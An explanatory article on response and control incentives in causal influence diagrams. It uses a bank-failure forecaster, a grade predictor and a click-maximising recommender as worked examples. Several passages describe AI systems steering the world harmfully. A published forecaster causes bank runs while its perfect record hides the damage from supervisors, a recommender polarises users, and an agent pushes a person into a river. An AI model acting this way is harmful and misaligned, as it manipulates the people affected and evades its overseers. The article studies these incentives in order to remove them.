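# Response Incentives and Control Incentives: Tracking the World versus Steering It

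## Two questions about a system and a variable, and how to draw them

Response incentives and control incentives are two concepts for analysing a system that makes decisions in order to score well on some objective. They answer two questions about the system's decision and a variable in the world. The first question is whether the best-scoring decision has to depend on the variable. If it does, there is a response incentive on that variable. The second is whether a decision earns its score by shaping the variable. If it does, there is a control incentive on that variable. A decision tracks the world when it depends on how the world is, and steers the world when the system chooses it for its effect on how the world will be. Control engineers use "tracking" to mean making a machine follow a target, which is steering in the sense used here.

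A content recommender described in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference. It picks posts for a user and is scored by the number of clicks. Its designers want its choice of posts to depend on the user's existing interests. They do not want it to feed the user polarising posts to make the clicks easier to predict, but the same score can reward that too. Tracking can also be unwanted, as in another of the paper's examples, where a university predicts applicants' grades and does not want the predictions to depend on race. A shutdown button, by contrast, is useful only if the system's behaviour depends on it.

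The distinction between tracking and steering matters to people who want tool AI, meaning AI systems that give people answers or plans without pursuing goals of their own in the world. Such a system has to track the world, because its answers would be useless if they didn't depend on it, but these people hope it need not steer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations instead of acting on the world, and they already worry about election forecasts that influence the result. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build the design around the same distinction, between honestly predicting the consequences of actions and making predictions in order to influence outcomes.

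### A forecaster and a bank

Suppose a forecasting system has to announce whether a bank will fail next month. The bank is weak with probability 0.3 and otherwise sound. The system can't observe the bank's condition directly, but it receives an audit report that is correct 90% of the time, whether the bank is weak or sound. The system scores 1 if its forecast turns out right and 0 if not.

The example has two versions. In the sealed version, nobody reads the forecast until the month is over, and the bank fails if and only if it is weak. In the published version, depositors read the forecast and can act on it. A forecast of failure causes a run, which makes the bank fail even if it was sound. A forecast of survival changes nothing, so the bank still fails if and only if it is weak.

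Out of 100 such banks, 30 are weak. The audit correctly reports weakness in 27 of them and wrongly reports it in 7 of the 70 sound banks. A report of weakness therefore raises the probability that the bank is weak from 0.3 to 27/34, or about 0.79, and a clean report lowers it to about 0.05.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a closely related case, in which a respected question-answering system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors read the prediction, lose confidence, and may cause the bankruptcy.

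### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes are marked as decisions and others as utilities. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The system chooses the values of the decision nodes. Utility nodes hold the score, and the system's task is to maximise their expected total. The world determines the values of all the other nodes.

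Both versions of the bank example have the same five nodes and differ by one arrow. The nodes are the bank's condition, the audit report, the forecast (the decision), the outcome (the bank fails or survives) and the score (the utility).

| Arrow | What it stands for | Sealed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| condition → audit report | the auditor examines the bank | yes | yes |
| audit report → forecast | the forecaster sees the report | yes | yes |
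| condition → outcome | a weak bank fails | yes | yes |
| forecast → score | the score compares the forecast with the outcome | yes | yes |
| outcome → score | the same comparison, from the other side | yes | yes |
| forecast → outcome | an announcement of failure sets off a run | no | yes |

The arrow from the audit report to the forecast is an information link, as is any arrow into a decision node. An information link means only that the system has the information when it decides; a good decision might not use it. No arrow runs from the condition to the forecast because the forecaster never sees the condition directly.

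A directed path is a route through the graph that follows every arrow forwards. In both versions, a directed path runs from the condition through the audit report to the forecast. The published version also has a directed path from the forecast through the outcome to the score. The sealed version doesn't, because the forecast can't affect the bank, so the forecast affects the score only directly. The graphical tests for both kinds of incentive consist of checking for directed paths.

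The graph cannot contain loops, so the bank's state appears twice, as its condition before the forecast and its outcome afterwards. This is the usual way to draw anything that both affects a decision and is affected by it. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, does the same with prices and quantities, which seem to cause each other. Drawing them as a sequence over time removes the loop.

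Every ordinary node comes with a rule that fixes how it behaves given its causes, such as the audit's 90% accuracy. A decision node comes with no rule. Supplying one means choosing a policy, a rule that turns what the system observes into its decision. With two possible reports and two possible forecasts, the forecaster has four policies that involve no randomness. In the sealed version, repeating the report's verdict scores 0.9 on average, always announcing survival 0.7, always announcing failure 0.3, and contradicting the report 0.1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected score, so here the forecaster should follow the audit. (Mixing policies at random cannot beat the best of them.)

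Once a policy is in place, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, and we can ask what would happen if we intervened on a variable, setting its value from outside and cutting it off from its usual causes. Suppose a forger replaces the audit report with one that reads "weak", whatever the auditor found. A forecaster that follows the report now announces failure. A genuine report of weakness would have raised the probability that the bank is weak from 0.3 to 0.79, but the forged one leaves it at 0.3. In the sealed version, the forecast is therefore right only 30% of the time.

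Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, makes the same point with a lawn and a sprinkler that is on half the time. The grass is nearly always healthy when the sprinkler is on and unhealthy when it is off, so someone who sees healthy grass can be 90% sure that the sprinkler is on. But someone who transplants healthy grass onto the lawn learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability that it is on stays at 50%.

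An intervention can be softer than a forgery and change only the rule by which a variable responds to its causes, as when the bank hires a better auditor whose reports are right 99% of the time. When we ask what a decision responds to, we hold the policy fixed during the intervention, so the forecaster can't learn about the forger and adapt.

### When an observation adds nothing

Influence travels only forwards along an arrow, but information can travel both ways. As Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in an introductory post on incentives, rain and wet ground are evidence of each other, but wet ground doesn't cause rain. We can therefore find what a decision can influence by following arrows forwards. To find what an observation can reveal, we also have to consider routes that run against the arrows, using a test called d-separation.

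We can add one node to the bank example for a newspaper's short summary of the audit report, which occasionally contains misprints. A forecaster who reads both learns nothing more about the bank from the summary, because everything it reveals about the bank comes from the report. If the forecaster had only the summary, a mention of weakness would raise the estimated chance of failure. Information would then flow from the summary back to the report, back again to the bank's condition, and forward to the outcome. Everitt and colleagues make the same point in their 2019 paper with a fitness tracker, where an estimate of walking distance that comes entirely from the step count is useless to a system that already has the step count.

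A path between two variables is closed at any node whose value the decision-maker already knows, unless two arrows of the path meet head to head at that node. In that case, the path starts out closed there and opens when the decision-maker learns the value of the node or of something downstream of it. In Shachter's example, a visitor starts sneezing at a friend's house. A cold and a cat allergy are independent until she sneezes. After that, scratches on the furniture make a cold less likely, because they suggest a cat, which could explain the sneezing.

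Two variables are d-separated, given what the decision-maker knows, when every path between them is closed. Learning one then provides no further information about the other, whatever the probabilities in the model. An optimal policy can ignore any observation that is d-separated from the score, given the decision and all the other observations. The newspaper summary meets this condition because all its remaining paths to the score are closed at the report or the forecast. Such an observation is called nonrequisite, and the test for response incentives begins by deleting its arrow into the decision.

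### Where the framework came from

Influence diagrams began as an aid to human decision-makers. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) dates their first use to 1973, when analysts modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and tried to measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected there. There were too many possible scenarios for a decision tree, which needs a separate branch for every sequence of events. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) describes how a single diagram came to replace such trees, which were awkward to handle.

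Two measures from this tradition are also used to analyze AI. In 1966, Ronald Howard defined the value of information as how much better a decision-maker could score by observing a variable before deciding. Ross Shachter's work in the 1980s added the value of control, which is how much better the decision-maker could score by also setting how a variable behaves, whether or not there is any way to do so.

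Carey points out that these early influence diagrams specify what follows from a decision, but not what would happen if someone intervened on any other variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed causal models that do specify this. In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid combined the two approaches by adding decisions and utilities to a model in which one can also intervene on every other variable.

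In a 2019 paper, Everitt, Ortega and two colleagues at DeepMind applied the diagrams to AI objectives. Decision analysts had used them to help people decide well, but the AI researchers used them to predict what a machine learning system would do if training made it good at its objective. The 2021 paper introduced response incentives and gave the present definition of control incentives, with a graphical test for each.

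Some of the terms have changed, which can confuse readers of the older papers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that "observation incentive" became "value of information" and "intervention incentive" became "value of control". "Control incentive" became "instrumental control incentive", to stress that control is a means to the score and not a side effect, though the shorter name is still convenient. Other groups have since adopted the framework. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists among the framework's uses the study of reward tampering, in which a system modifies its own reward function, and attempts to define honesty, deception and manipulation.

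### What the analysis describes

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-lived personal AI agents, calls this kind of analysis descriptive, meaning that somebody supplies a causal graph and the analysis identifies what the agent has an incentive to do. The result describes what an objective rewards if the graph is accurate, rather than how any particular system behaves.

The diagram can be wrong. If a clerk leaks the sealed forecast to depositors, the diagram drawn for a sealed forecast no longer supports any conclusion about the forecaster's incentives. Everitt and colleagues accept in the 2021 paper that the causal relations must be known, but add that many of them follow directly from the designers' choices. The system can also fall short of optimal behaviour. The 2019 paper assumes perfect rationality, which it says is almost always unrealistic, because increasingly intelligent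 systems approach rational behaviour as a limit. That seems a fair reason to study the limit, but it leaves open how close a given system is to it. Everitt and colleagues note in their post that computing constraints and the choice of learning algorithm also shape behaviour.

Even in a correct diagram, the arrows alone show only which incentives are possible. If the audit in the sealed diagram were right 65% of the time instead of 90%, the diagram would stay the same. A finding of weakness would still raise the probability of failure from 0.3 to about 0.44, but survival would remain the better bet after either report, so the best policy would be to always announce survival and ignore the audit.

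## Response incentives: when a decision should depend on a variable

A forecaster should follow an audit that is right 90% of the time and ignore one that is right 65% of the time. The value of information measures this difference in usefulness. It is the best expected score the system could reach with an arrow from the variable to the decision, minus the best it could reach without that arrow. The rest of the model stays the same, though the system may change its policy to suit. Carey gives the example of a player who scores 1 for guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess. Seeing the coin before guessing raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5.

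In the sealed forecast, the best a forecaster can do without the audit report is always announce survival, which scores 0.70. Following the report scores 0.90, so the report is worth 0.20.

We can also ask what a variable would be worth if the system could see it. A forecaster that saw the bank's condition directly would always be right. Seeing the condition would be worth 0.10 to a forecaster that already had the report, and 0.30 to one that didn't. The report would be worth nothing to a forecaster that could already see the condition. The value of information therefore depends on what else the system observes.

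An observation is material if removing it would lower the best score the system can reach. If the audit is right with probability p, where p is above 0.5, following it scores p. Always announcing survival scores 0.70, so the audit is material only if p is above 0.70.

### Deleting the links that cannot matter

Finding out whether an observation is material requires probabilities, but a diagram without numbers can sometimes show that an observation is immaterial. It does so when the observation is nonrequisite, meaning that it is d-separated from the parts of the score that the decision can influence, given the decision and the other observations. If the forecaster also received a point whenever it rained, a weather report would help to predict its score but would still be nonrequisite, because a forecast about a bank cannot affect the weather.

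Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper gives a way to check by hand whether an observation is requisite. You first mark the decision and every observation except the one you are testing. You then follow the arrows forwards from the decision to a utility node, and look for a route from there to the observation. The route may run backwards through unmarked nodes and turn forwards at any of them. Once it is running forwards, it can turn back only at a marked node, and it can't continue forwards through one. The observation is requisite if some route reaches it.

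Suppose the forecaster reads both the audit report and the newspaper's summary of it. To test the report, we follow the path from the forecast to the score, back to the outcome, back to the bank's condition, and forwards to the report. We can reach the report, so it is requisite. To test the summary, we follow the same path, but the report is now marked and blocks the path, so the summary is nonrequisite.

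Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into the decision gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that a system with a single decision can always lose all these observations together without lowering its best score. This holds even when two observations make each other redundant. If the newspaper never printed an error, for example, a forecaster with either the report or the summary wouldn't need the other, but deleting both would leave it with neither. Only the summary's link is deleted, because the test depends on the arrows rather than the probabilities, and the summary gets its content from the report.

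When a system makes several decisions, deleting one link can make another nonrequisite, so the deletions have to go step by step. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proved that a link from an ordinary variable can carry valuable information if the link survives this process. The proof assumes that the system can make each decision well without knowing which rules it followed in earlier ones.

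### The definition and the test

A material observation is useful to know, and it also changes what an optimal system does. The value of information extends the first property to variables that the system doesn't observe. Everitt and colleagues extend the second to unobserved variables with the concept of a response incentive.

Defining a response incentive requires comparing a decision with what it would have been if a variable had been different. To allow this comparison, the model puts all randomness in background variables. One setting of these variables, written ε, fixes everything that happens to a particular bank, including whether the auditor makes a mistake. Under a given policy, D(ε) is the decision in that setting, and Dₓ(ε) is the decision in the same setting after an intervention sets the variable X to x. The policy responds to X if Dₓ(ε) differs from D(ε) for at least one value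 x and one setting ε. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

When the auditor correctly judges a sound bank, the report is clean and the forecaster announces survival. If the bank were weak but nothing else changed, the auditor would still judge it correctly, so the report would indicate weakness and the forecaster would announce failure. When the audit is 90% accurate, following the report is the only optimal policy, so both the report and the bank's condition have a response incentive, even though the forecaster never sees the condition.

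The definition requires every optimal policy to respond because a policy can respond to something without scoring any better for it. If the audit were right exactly 70% of the time, following it and ignoring it would score the same. A forecaster that followed it would respond to the report, but one that ignored it would be equally optimal, so there would be no response incentive.

The graphical test is a theorem in the 2021 paper. A diagram is compatible with a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. "Compatible" means at least one way of filling in the diagram's rules and probabilities produces the incentive.

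*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) had stated an equivalent test in terms of ability and interest. The system is able to respond to X if a directed path leads from X to something it observes. It has an interest in responding if its decision can affect the score and that observation adds information about the score.

The variable X need not have anything to do with the score. Suppose a rare software fault makes an audit report come out clean whatever the auditor found. The fault is unrelated to the bank's health, but it can turn a report of weakness into a clean one, which changes the forecast. As long as such faults are rare, following the report remains the only optimal policy, so there is a response incentive on the fault. A system that relies on a source of evidence will respond to whatever affects that source, including errors and forgeries.

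A response incentive concerns whether a variable affects a decision. Decision analysts use a similar word for the reverse relation, in which a decision affects a variable. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman, 2013) bases its definition of cause and effect on "unresponsiveness" in this sense. The bank's outcome, for example, is responsive to a published forecast.

### Why the test works in both directions

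To show that the test never wrongly rules out a response incentive, suppose that the minimal reduction contains no directed path from X to the decision. We can give any optimal policy a constant in place of each nonrequisite observation, such as a newspaper summary that always reads "sound". The policy scores as well as before, because the real summary added no information about the score. The decision now depends only on the requisite observations, and X affects none of them. So some optimal policy doesn't respond to X, which means there is no response incentive on X, whatever the probabilities are.

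To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram whose minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision and construct a model of it in which the incentive is present. In the simplest form of this model, X is a switch normally set to 1. A coin lands on either 1 or −1, and the system observes the coin's value multiplied by the switch's. Its score is its decision multiplied by the coin's value. While the switch is at 1, the system observes the coin's exact value, so it can copy that value and score 1 every time.

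If the switch is instead set to 0, the system observes 0 however the coin lands. Its decisions then don't depend on the coin, so they score 0 on average under any policy. If an optimal policy made the same decisions as before, they would still score 1. Every optimal policy must therefore respond to the switch.

Some observations are informative only in combination with others. For these cases, the construction uses a row of coins, and the score depends on how the last one landed. The system sees the first coin, and each of its other observations shows only whether two neighbouring coins match. It can work out how the last coin landed only if it has all of these observations.

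The proof also has to show that the best decision depends on the observation, because an observation can carry information about the score without affecting that decision. The 65% audit carries information about the bank, but the best forecast ignores it. Everitt and colleagues point out that Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt at a proof for the value of information left out this step.

### The outcome has no response incentive

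There is no response incentive on the outcome, even though the forecaster's task is to predict it. Suppose that at the end of the month a regulator closes a sound bank for reasons unrelated to its health. The forecast, made weeks earlier, doesn't change. In both versions of the example, no directed path runs from the outcome to the forecast, because the outcome comes after the forecast and can't cause it. Everitt and colleagues make the same point in their post on incentives with the example of a man who waters his lawn according to the weather forecast. His decision responds to the forecast and the weather but can't respond to how green the grass will be.

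The forecast still agrees with the outcome 90% of the time, because the bank's condition is a cause of both. If a lottery decided which banks failed, with 30% failing as before, the forecaster would announce failure for the same 34 banks in every 100, but only about 56% of its forecasts would be right. We say that a predictor tracks its target when the two are correlated through shared causes. The predictor responds to those causes, and to anything else that affects its evidence.

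In the sealed version, the outcome has a value of information of 0.10, because a forecaster that could see it in advance would score 1 instead of 0.90. In the published version, we can't ask whether the outcome has value of information. The forecast affects the outcome, so an arrow from the outcome back to the forecast would create a loop.

If an aircraft's altimeter is broken beyond repair, the pilot would still benefit from knowing the altitude, so altitude has value of information. But the pilot's decisions can't respond to it. Carey and colleagues introduced response incentives partly because of variables like this. They argue that counting every variable a system would benefit from knowing overstates how many shape its behaviour.

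### Predicting grades

Conversely, a variable can have a response incentive but no value of information. In the grade-prediction example, a university's predictor is given each applicant's gender and high school and is rewarded for accurately predicting their grade. By assumption, an applicant's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education determines their grade. Gender affects none of these.

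High school is requisite because it carries information about education and therefore about the grade. Gender is nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction removes its link to the predicted grade. The reduction keeps a directed path from race through high school to the predicted grade, so the diagram is compatible with a response incentive on race. But adding an applicant's race as an input would not improve the predictions, because race affects grades only through high school, which is already an input.

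If the university hides the applicants' high schools from the predictor, race no longer has any path to the prediction, so there can be no response incentive on it. But race can now have value of information, because the predictor could use it to infer something about the missing school. The table compares these cases with the sealed forecast. It shows what the diagram allows for the grades and what follows from the numbers for the bank.

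| Variable | Response incentive | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| race, when the predictor sees the high school | yes | no |
| race, when the high school is hidden | no | yes |
| gender | no | no |
| the bank's condition | yes | yes |
| the bank's outcome | no | yes |

Designers want a system to respond to a shutdown command, but many would object to a predictor that responds to race. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard for such cases called counterfactual fairness. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for a person with given observed details, the probability of every decision would be the same had a sensitive attribute such as race been different. This comparison includes any effects the different value would have on other variables in the diagram.

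Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on it. An older result shows only when such unfairness is possible, which is whenever a directed path runs from the attribute to the decision. In the grade example, such paths run from both race and gender. A predictor could penalise applicants for their gender, but this would not make it more accurate. If there is a response incentive on race, however, every maximally accurate predictor is counterfactually unfair with respect to race.

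Hiding the high school solves this problem but leaves the predictor with only gender, which carries no information about grades, so the best it can do is predict the same grade for everyone. The same link lets the predictor respond to the quality of an applicant's education and makes it respond to race. Race also has value of information, so if a later input to the redesigned system happened to correlate with race, the predictor would have an incentive to use it.

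Not everyone agrees that a response to race is always unfair. Carey and colleagues discuss a system that estimates the risk of car accidents from people's addresses, where race affects where people live. Some would say that using addresses is reasonable, even though race then affects the estimate indirectly. Carey and colleagues suggest counting an incentive as unfair only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. By that standard, neither the accident estimator nor the grade predictor that sees the high school would have an unfair incentive, because knowing people's race would not improve either system's predictions.

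Admissions to Berkeley illustrate why the value of information helps here. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both consider applicants' choice of department. One wants to fill the right number of places in each department, while the other wants to admit fewer women and uses the choice of department as a stand-in for gender. Gender affects admissions by the same route at both universities, so the route doesn't distinguish them. But only the university that wants fewer women would benefit from knowing an applicant's gender.

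The combined test therefore distinguishes a system that uses information as a proxy for a sensitive attribute from one that uses the same information for its own sake. It won't satisfy someone who thinks the way race determines a person's school or address is itself unjust, because that person would object to any response incentive on race.

### What the test leaves open

If the test rules out a response incentive, no model that fits the diagram has one, but a model may also lack the incentive when the test allows it. Carey notes that nobody has established how often incentives are present when a diagram allows them. He suggests a proof along the lines of the known d-separation result that variables with an open path between them are dependent in almost all models.

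The sealed forecast shows that such a result can't hold for every diagram. An audit that is right between 30% and 70% of the time doesn't change the best score. (Below 30%, the forecaster should announce the opposite of what the report indicates.) So the response incentive is absent over a wide range of accuracies, not just at a few exceptional values.

This happens because the forecaster has only two possible announcements. Suppose it instead announced a probability of failure and lost points according to the square of its error. With an audit that is 65% accurate, it should announce about 0.44 after a finding of weakness and about 0.19 after a clean report. Any audit with an accuracy other than exactly 50% would then be material. The diagram is the same under both ways of scoring, so it can't show which is in use.

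The test also doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. An audit that is right 71% of the time is worth 0.01 and one that is right 99% of the time is worth 0.29, but both have a response incentive. The definition counts a policy as responding even if its decision changes in only one improbable setting. However, *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) explains that d-separation in a diagram can sometimes show that one variable is worth at least as much as another. Once we know the bank's condition, the audit report adds no information about the outcome, so the condition must be worth at least as much as the report to a forecaster that has neither. In this example they are worth 0.30 and 0.20, though we can't get these figures from the diagram alone.

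Response incentives also depend on which way the arrows point. The value of information depends only on which observations go with which outcomes under each policy, so we can calculate it without knowing what causes what. Everitt and colleagues show the difference by reversing an arrow. Suppose someone reversed the arrow in the sealed forecast diagram, so that it ran from the audit report to the bank's condition, and adjusted the probabilities to match. All the scores would stay the same, and the report would still be worth 0.20. But no directed path would lead from the condition to the forecast, so the response incentive on the condition would disappear. Records of past reports and failures fit both diagrams equally well. We know which one is right only because we know that auditors examine banks, and that a report doesn't make a bank weak.

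## Control incentives: when a decision should shape a variable

The forecaster could score better by learning more about the bank or by deciding what happens to it. The value of control for a variable is the best expected score the system could reach if it could also choose the rule by which that variable responds to its causes, minus the best expected score it can reach already. The rest of the diagram stays the same, so the new rule can use only the causes the variable already has.

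In the sealed forecast, a forecaster with power over the outcome could make every bank fail, announce failure every time and score 1.00. Without that power its best score is 0.90, so the value of control over the outcome is 0.10. Power over the bank's condition would be worth the same, because a weak bank always fails. Power over the audit report would also be worth 0.10, even though the report has no effect on the bank. The forecaster could make the audit perfectly accurate and would then always be right.

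Everitt and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that a diagram allows a positive value of control over a variable exactly when the diagram's minimal reduction contains a directed path from the variable to the score. The audit report has such a path through the forecast. The newspaper's summary of the report has none, because the reduction deletes its only outgoing link, the information link to the forecast.

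A variable can have value of control even if the system has no way to influence it. The sealed forecaster would benefit from controlling the outcome, the condition and the report, but it can't affect any of them. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent resigning immediately, even when no move could make that happen. A list of everything a system would benefit from controlling is therefore too broad for predicting what it will do.

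### One decision in two copies

A control incentive is present only on variables that the system can affect and that affect the score. Everitt and colleagues test both conditions at once by asking whether an optimal policy's score would change if a single variable X took the value it would have had under a different decision, while the decision itself stayed the same.

X(d) is the value that X would have taken if the system had chosen d, and U(X(d)) is the total score when the system makes its actual decision but X has the value X(d). After an observation o, there is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which E[U(X(d)) | o] differs from E[U | o]. U(X(d)) is a nested counterfactual because we first work out what X would have been under d, and then what the score would have been if X had taken that value.

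In their post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues explain this by splitting the decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the decision's remaining effects. If changing the first copy alone changes the score, there is a control incentive on X. With the published forecast, we can picture sending one copy of the announcement to the depositors and another to the scorekeeper. The depositors' copy affects the score only through what happens to the bank, and the scorekeeper's copy affects it only by being compared with that outcome.

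The change in the score can be positive or negative. Carey and colleagues describe a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. Suppose an online lecture helps students revise but makes fewer of them attend, and putting it online is still the better choice overall. If the lecture were online but attendance were what it would have been without the online version, the results would be higher. There is therefore a control incentive on attendance, even though the best decision reduces attendance. Statisticians call this kind of difference in results a natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect that passes through a particular variable.

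### The path test

A diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score, or from the decision to X if X is itself the score. This test doesn't require deleting nonrequisite observations first. Their links lead into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision can't return to it because the diagram has no loops.

To see that the test never wrongly rules out a control incentive, suppose no such path exists. Then either the decision can't reach X or X can't reach the score. In the first case, X has the same value whatever the system decides, so replacing X with X(d) doesn't change the score. In the second case, X(d) may differ from X, but the difference doesn't affect the score.

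To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram with a path from the decision through X to the score and build a model in which the incentive is present. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are fixed at 0. The score then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If X instead took the value it would have had if the decision were 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and the score would fall from 1 to 0.

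There is no control incentive on a side effect that doesn't affect the score, even if every optimal policy produces it. An example is depositors' anxiety about a forecast, if they don't act on it. Whether a control incentive exists also depends on what we mark as the decision. Carey describes a simple learning system that has a control incentive in one reasonable diagram and none in another.

### The two forecasts

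In the sealed forecast, no path runs from the forecast to the outcome, so there is no control incentive on the outcome, even though the value of control over it is 0.10. The only control incentive is on the score, which the forecaster raises by matching its forecast to an outcome it can't change.

The published forecast has a path from the forecast through the outcome to the score, so a control incentive on the outcome is possible. Whether it is present depends on the optimal policy. A forecaster that follows the audit announces failure for 34 of 100 banks. All 34 fail, including 7 sound banks that fail because of the announcement. It announces survival for the other 66, and 63 of them survive, so it scores 0.97. Always announcing survival scores 0.70, and contradicting the audit scores 0.73. Always announcing failure is the only optimal policy. It scores 1.00 because every bank fails once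 its failure is announced.

Now suppose the forecast remained "failure", but the bank's fate were what it would have been if survival had been announced. The bank would then fail only if it was weak, so the expected score would fall from 1.00 to about 0.79 if the audit had reported weakness, and to about 0.05 if the report was clean. There is a control incentive on the outcome in both cases.

The optimal forecaster now steers the bank's condition instead of tracking it, so it no longer uses the audit. The diagram still allows a response incentive on the bank's condition, but there is none here.

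| | Sealed forecast | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| optimal policy | follow the audit | always announce failure |
| best score | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| value of the audit report | 0.20 | 0 |
| response incentive on the bank's condition | yes | no |
| value of control over the outcome | 0.10 | 0 |
| control incentive on the outcome | no | yes |

The last two rows are consistent, though they may look contradictory. In the published forecast, extra power over the outcome would be worth nothing because the forecaster already has all the power it can use. So a zero value of control shows only that the system couldn't gain from more control, and the system may still have a control incentive.

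The forecaster with the perfect record is also the most destructive, because it brings down all 70 of the sound banks in every 100. A bank supervisor who looked only at forecasts and outcomes would find no errors and no sign of this damage.

Steering completely replaces tracking here because a run always brings down a sound bank. If a run did so only half the time, always announcing failure would score 0.65, while following the audit would score 0.935 and be optimal. The response incentive would return, and the control incentive would remain. After a report of weakness, an announcement of failure would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 79% if the bank fared as it would have after an announcement of survival. The forecaster should ignore the audit only if a run brings down a sound bank more than about 95% of the time.

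### The content recommender

The recommender that tries to get clicks has a similar structure to the published forecast. It uses a model of the user's original opinions to choose posts. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and both affect the clicks. In this diagram, the original opinions and the model of them have a positive value of control but no control incentive, because the recommender's choice comes after them. The later opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks, so there can be a control incentive on them, which is why the score can reward polarising posts.

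Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the recommender by predicted clicks. A separately trained model predicts how many clicks each post would get from the user as they originally were. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the score, so the control incentive on those opinions disappears. The recommender still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, and it still needs information about what the user likes. The predictions must not include the effects of earlier posts on the user, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered individually. Carey's version counts the clicks the user would have made after seeing posts that don't affect their opinions.

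Such a redesign can also create a response incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who prefers either comedy or drama and a recommender that knows which. The recommender can show comedy, drama or something addictive, and scores 1 if the user watches. The user watches anything that suits their taste and anything addictive. Matching the user's taste scores 1 every time, but so does always showing addictive content, which requires no knowledge of the user, so there is no response incentive on the user's taste. Scoring the recommender by what the user would watch if addictive content didn't tempt them makes matching their taste the only optimal policy, which creates the response incentive.

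### Leaving one path out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this kind of redesign into a general method. It applies to parts of the world they call delicate, such as people's political beliefs, for which a good reward is hard to write down and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A path-specific objective scores each action by its effects along every path except those through the delicate variable. For that variable, the calculation uses the value it would have had under some default action. The system then cannot improve its score by influencing the delicate variable, which removes the control incentive on that variable.

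We can apply this to the published forecast by treating the bank's fate as delicate and "survival" as the default announcement. The score compares each forecast with what would have happened if the forecaster had announced survival. Always announcing failure now scores only 0.30, following the audit scores 0.90, and the optimal policy is the same as in the sealed forecast. But if the default were "failure", every bank would count as a failure and the forecaster should again announce failure every time. Neither default creates a control incentive, so the absence of one doesn't guarantee a useful forecast.

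Farquhar and colleagues recommend simulating how the delicate variable would develop under a trusted policy. If that is impossible, designers can use a rule of thumb for how it usually develops, or hold it at its current value. Whichever they choose, the value must not depend on the action under evaluation, because that would restore the control incentive.

A system trained this way can still respond to the delicate variable. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person's position were fixed, so it has nothing to gain from pushing and takes the long path. When the agent was given a 10% chance of acting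 at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which was now clear. This may not be the behaviour everyone would want, but it shows that an agent can track the person's position without having a reason to change it.

### What the redesign assumes

The first difficulty is that nobody can observe hypothetical clicks. We can only observe what users click given their actual opinions and the posts they actually saw. For a single step, experiments are enough. For example, we could announce survival for a random sample of banks with bad audit reports and count how many fail. Over several steps, experiments generally aren't enough, because an early action affects later variables that influence the score both through the delicate variable and by other routes. To separate these influences, we would need to know what the same user would have done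 under two different histories. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can calculate this in a simulation, where they can assume the necessary facts, but need further assumptions or approximations elsewhere.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows one way to estimate the preferences users would have developed with a different recommender, or with none. The researchers train a model on records of what a recommender offered users and what those users chose. At each step, the model estimates a user's current preferences, then predicts their next choice using an assumed rule for how people choose. The researchers then run the model forwards with a different recommender to estimate how the user's preferences would have changed. To approximate having no recommender, they use one that offers content at random.

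The method depends on the assumed rule for how users choose, because the records don't include their preferences. Carroll and colleagues found that it still worked reasonably well when they deliberately got the rule somewhat wrong. But they tested it only on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew, and they caution that real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways.

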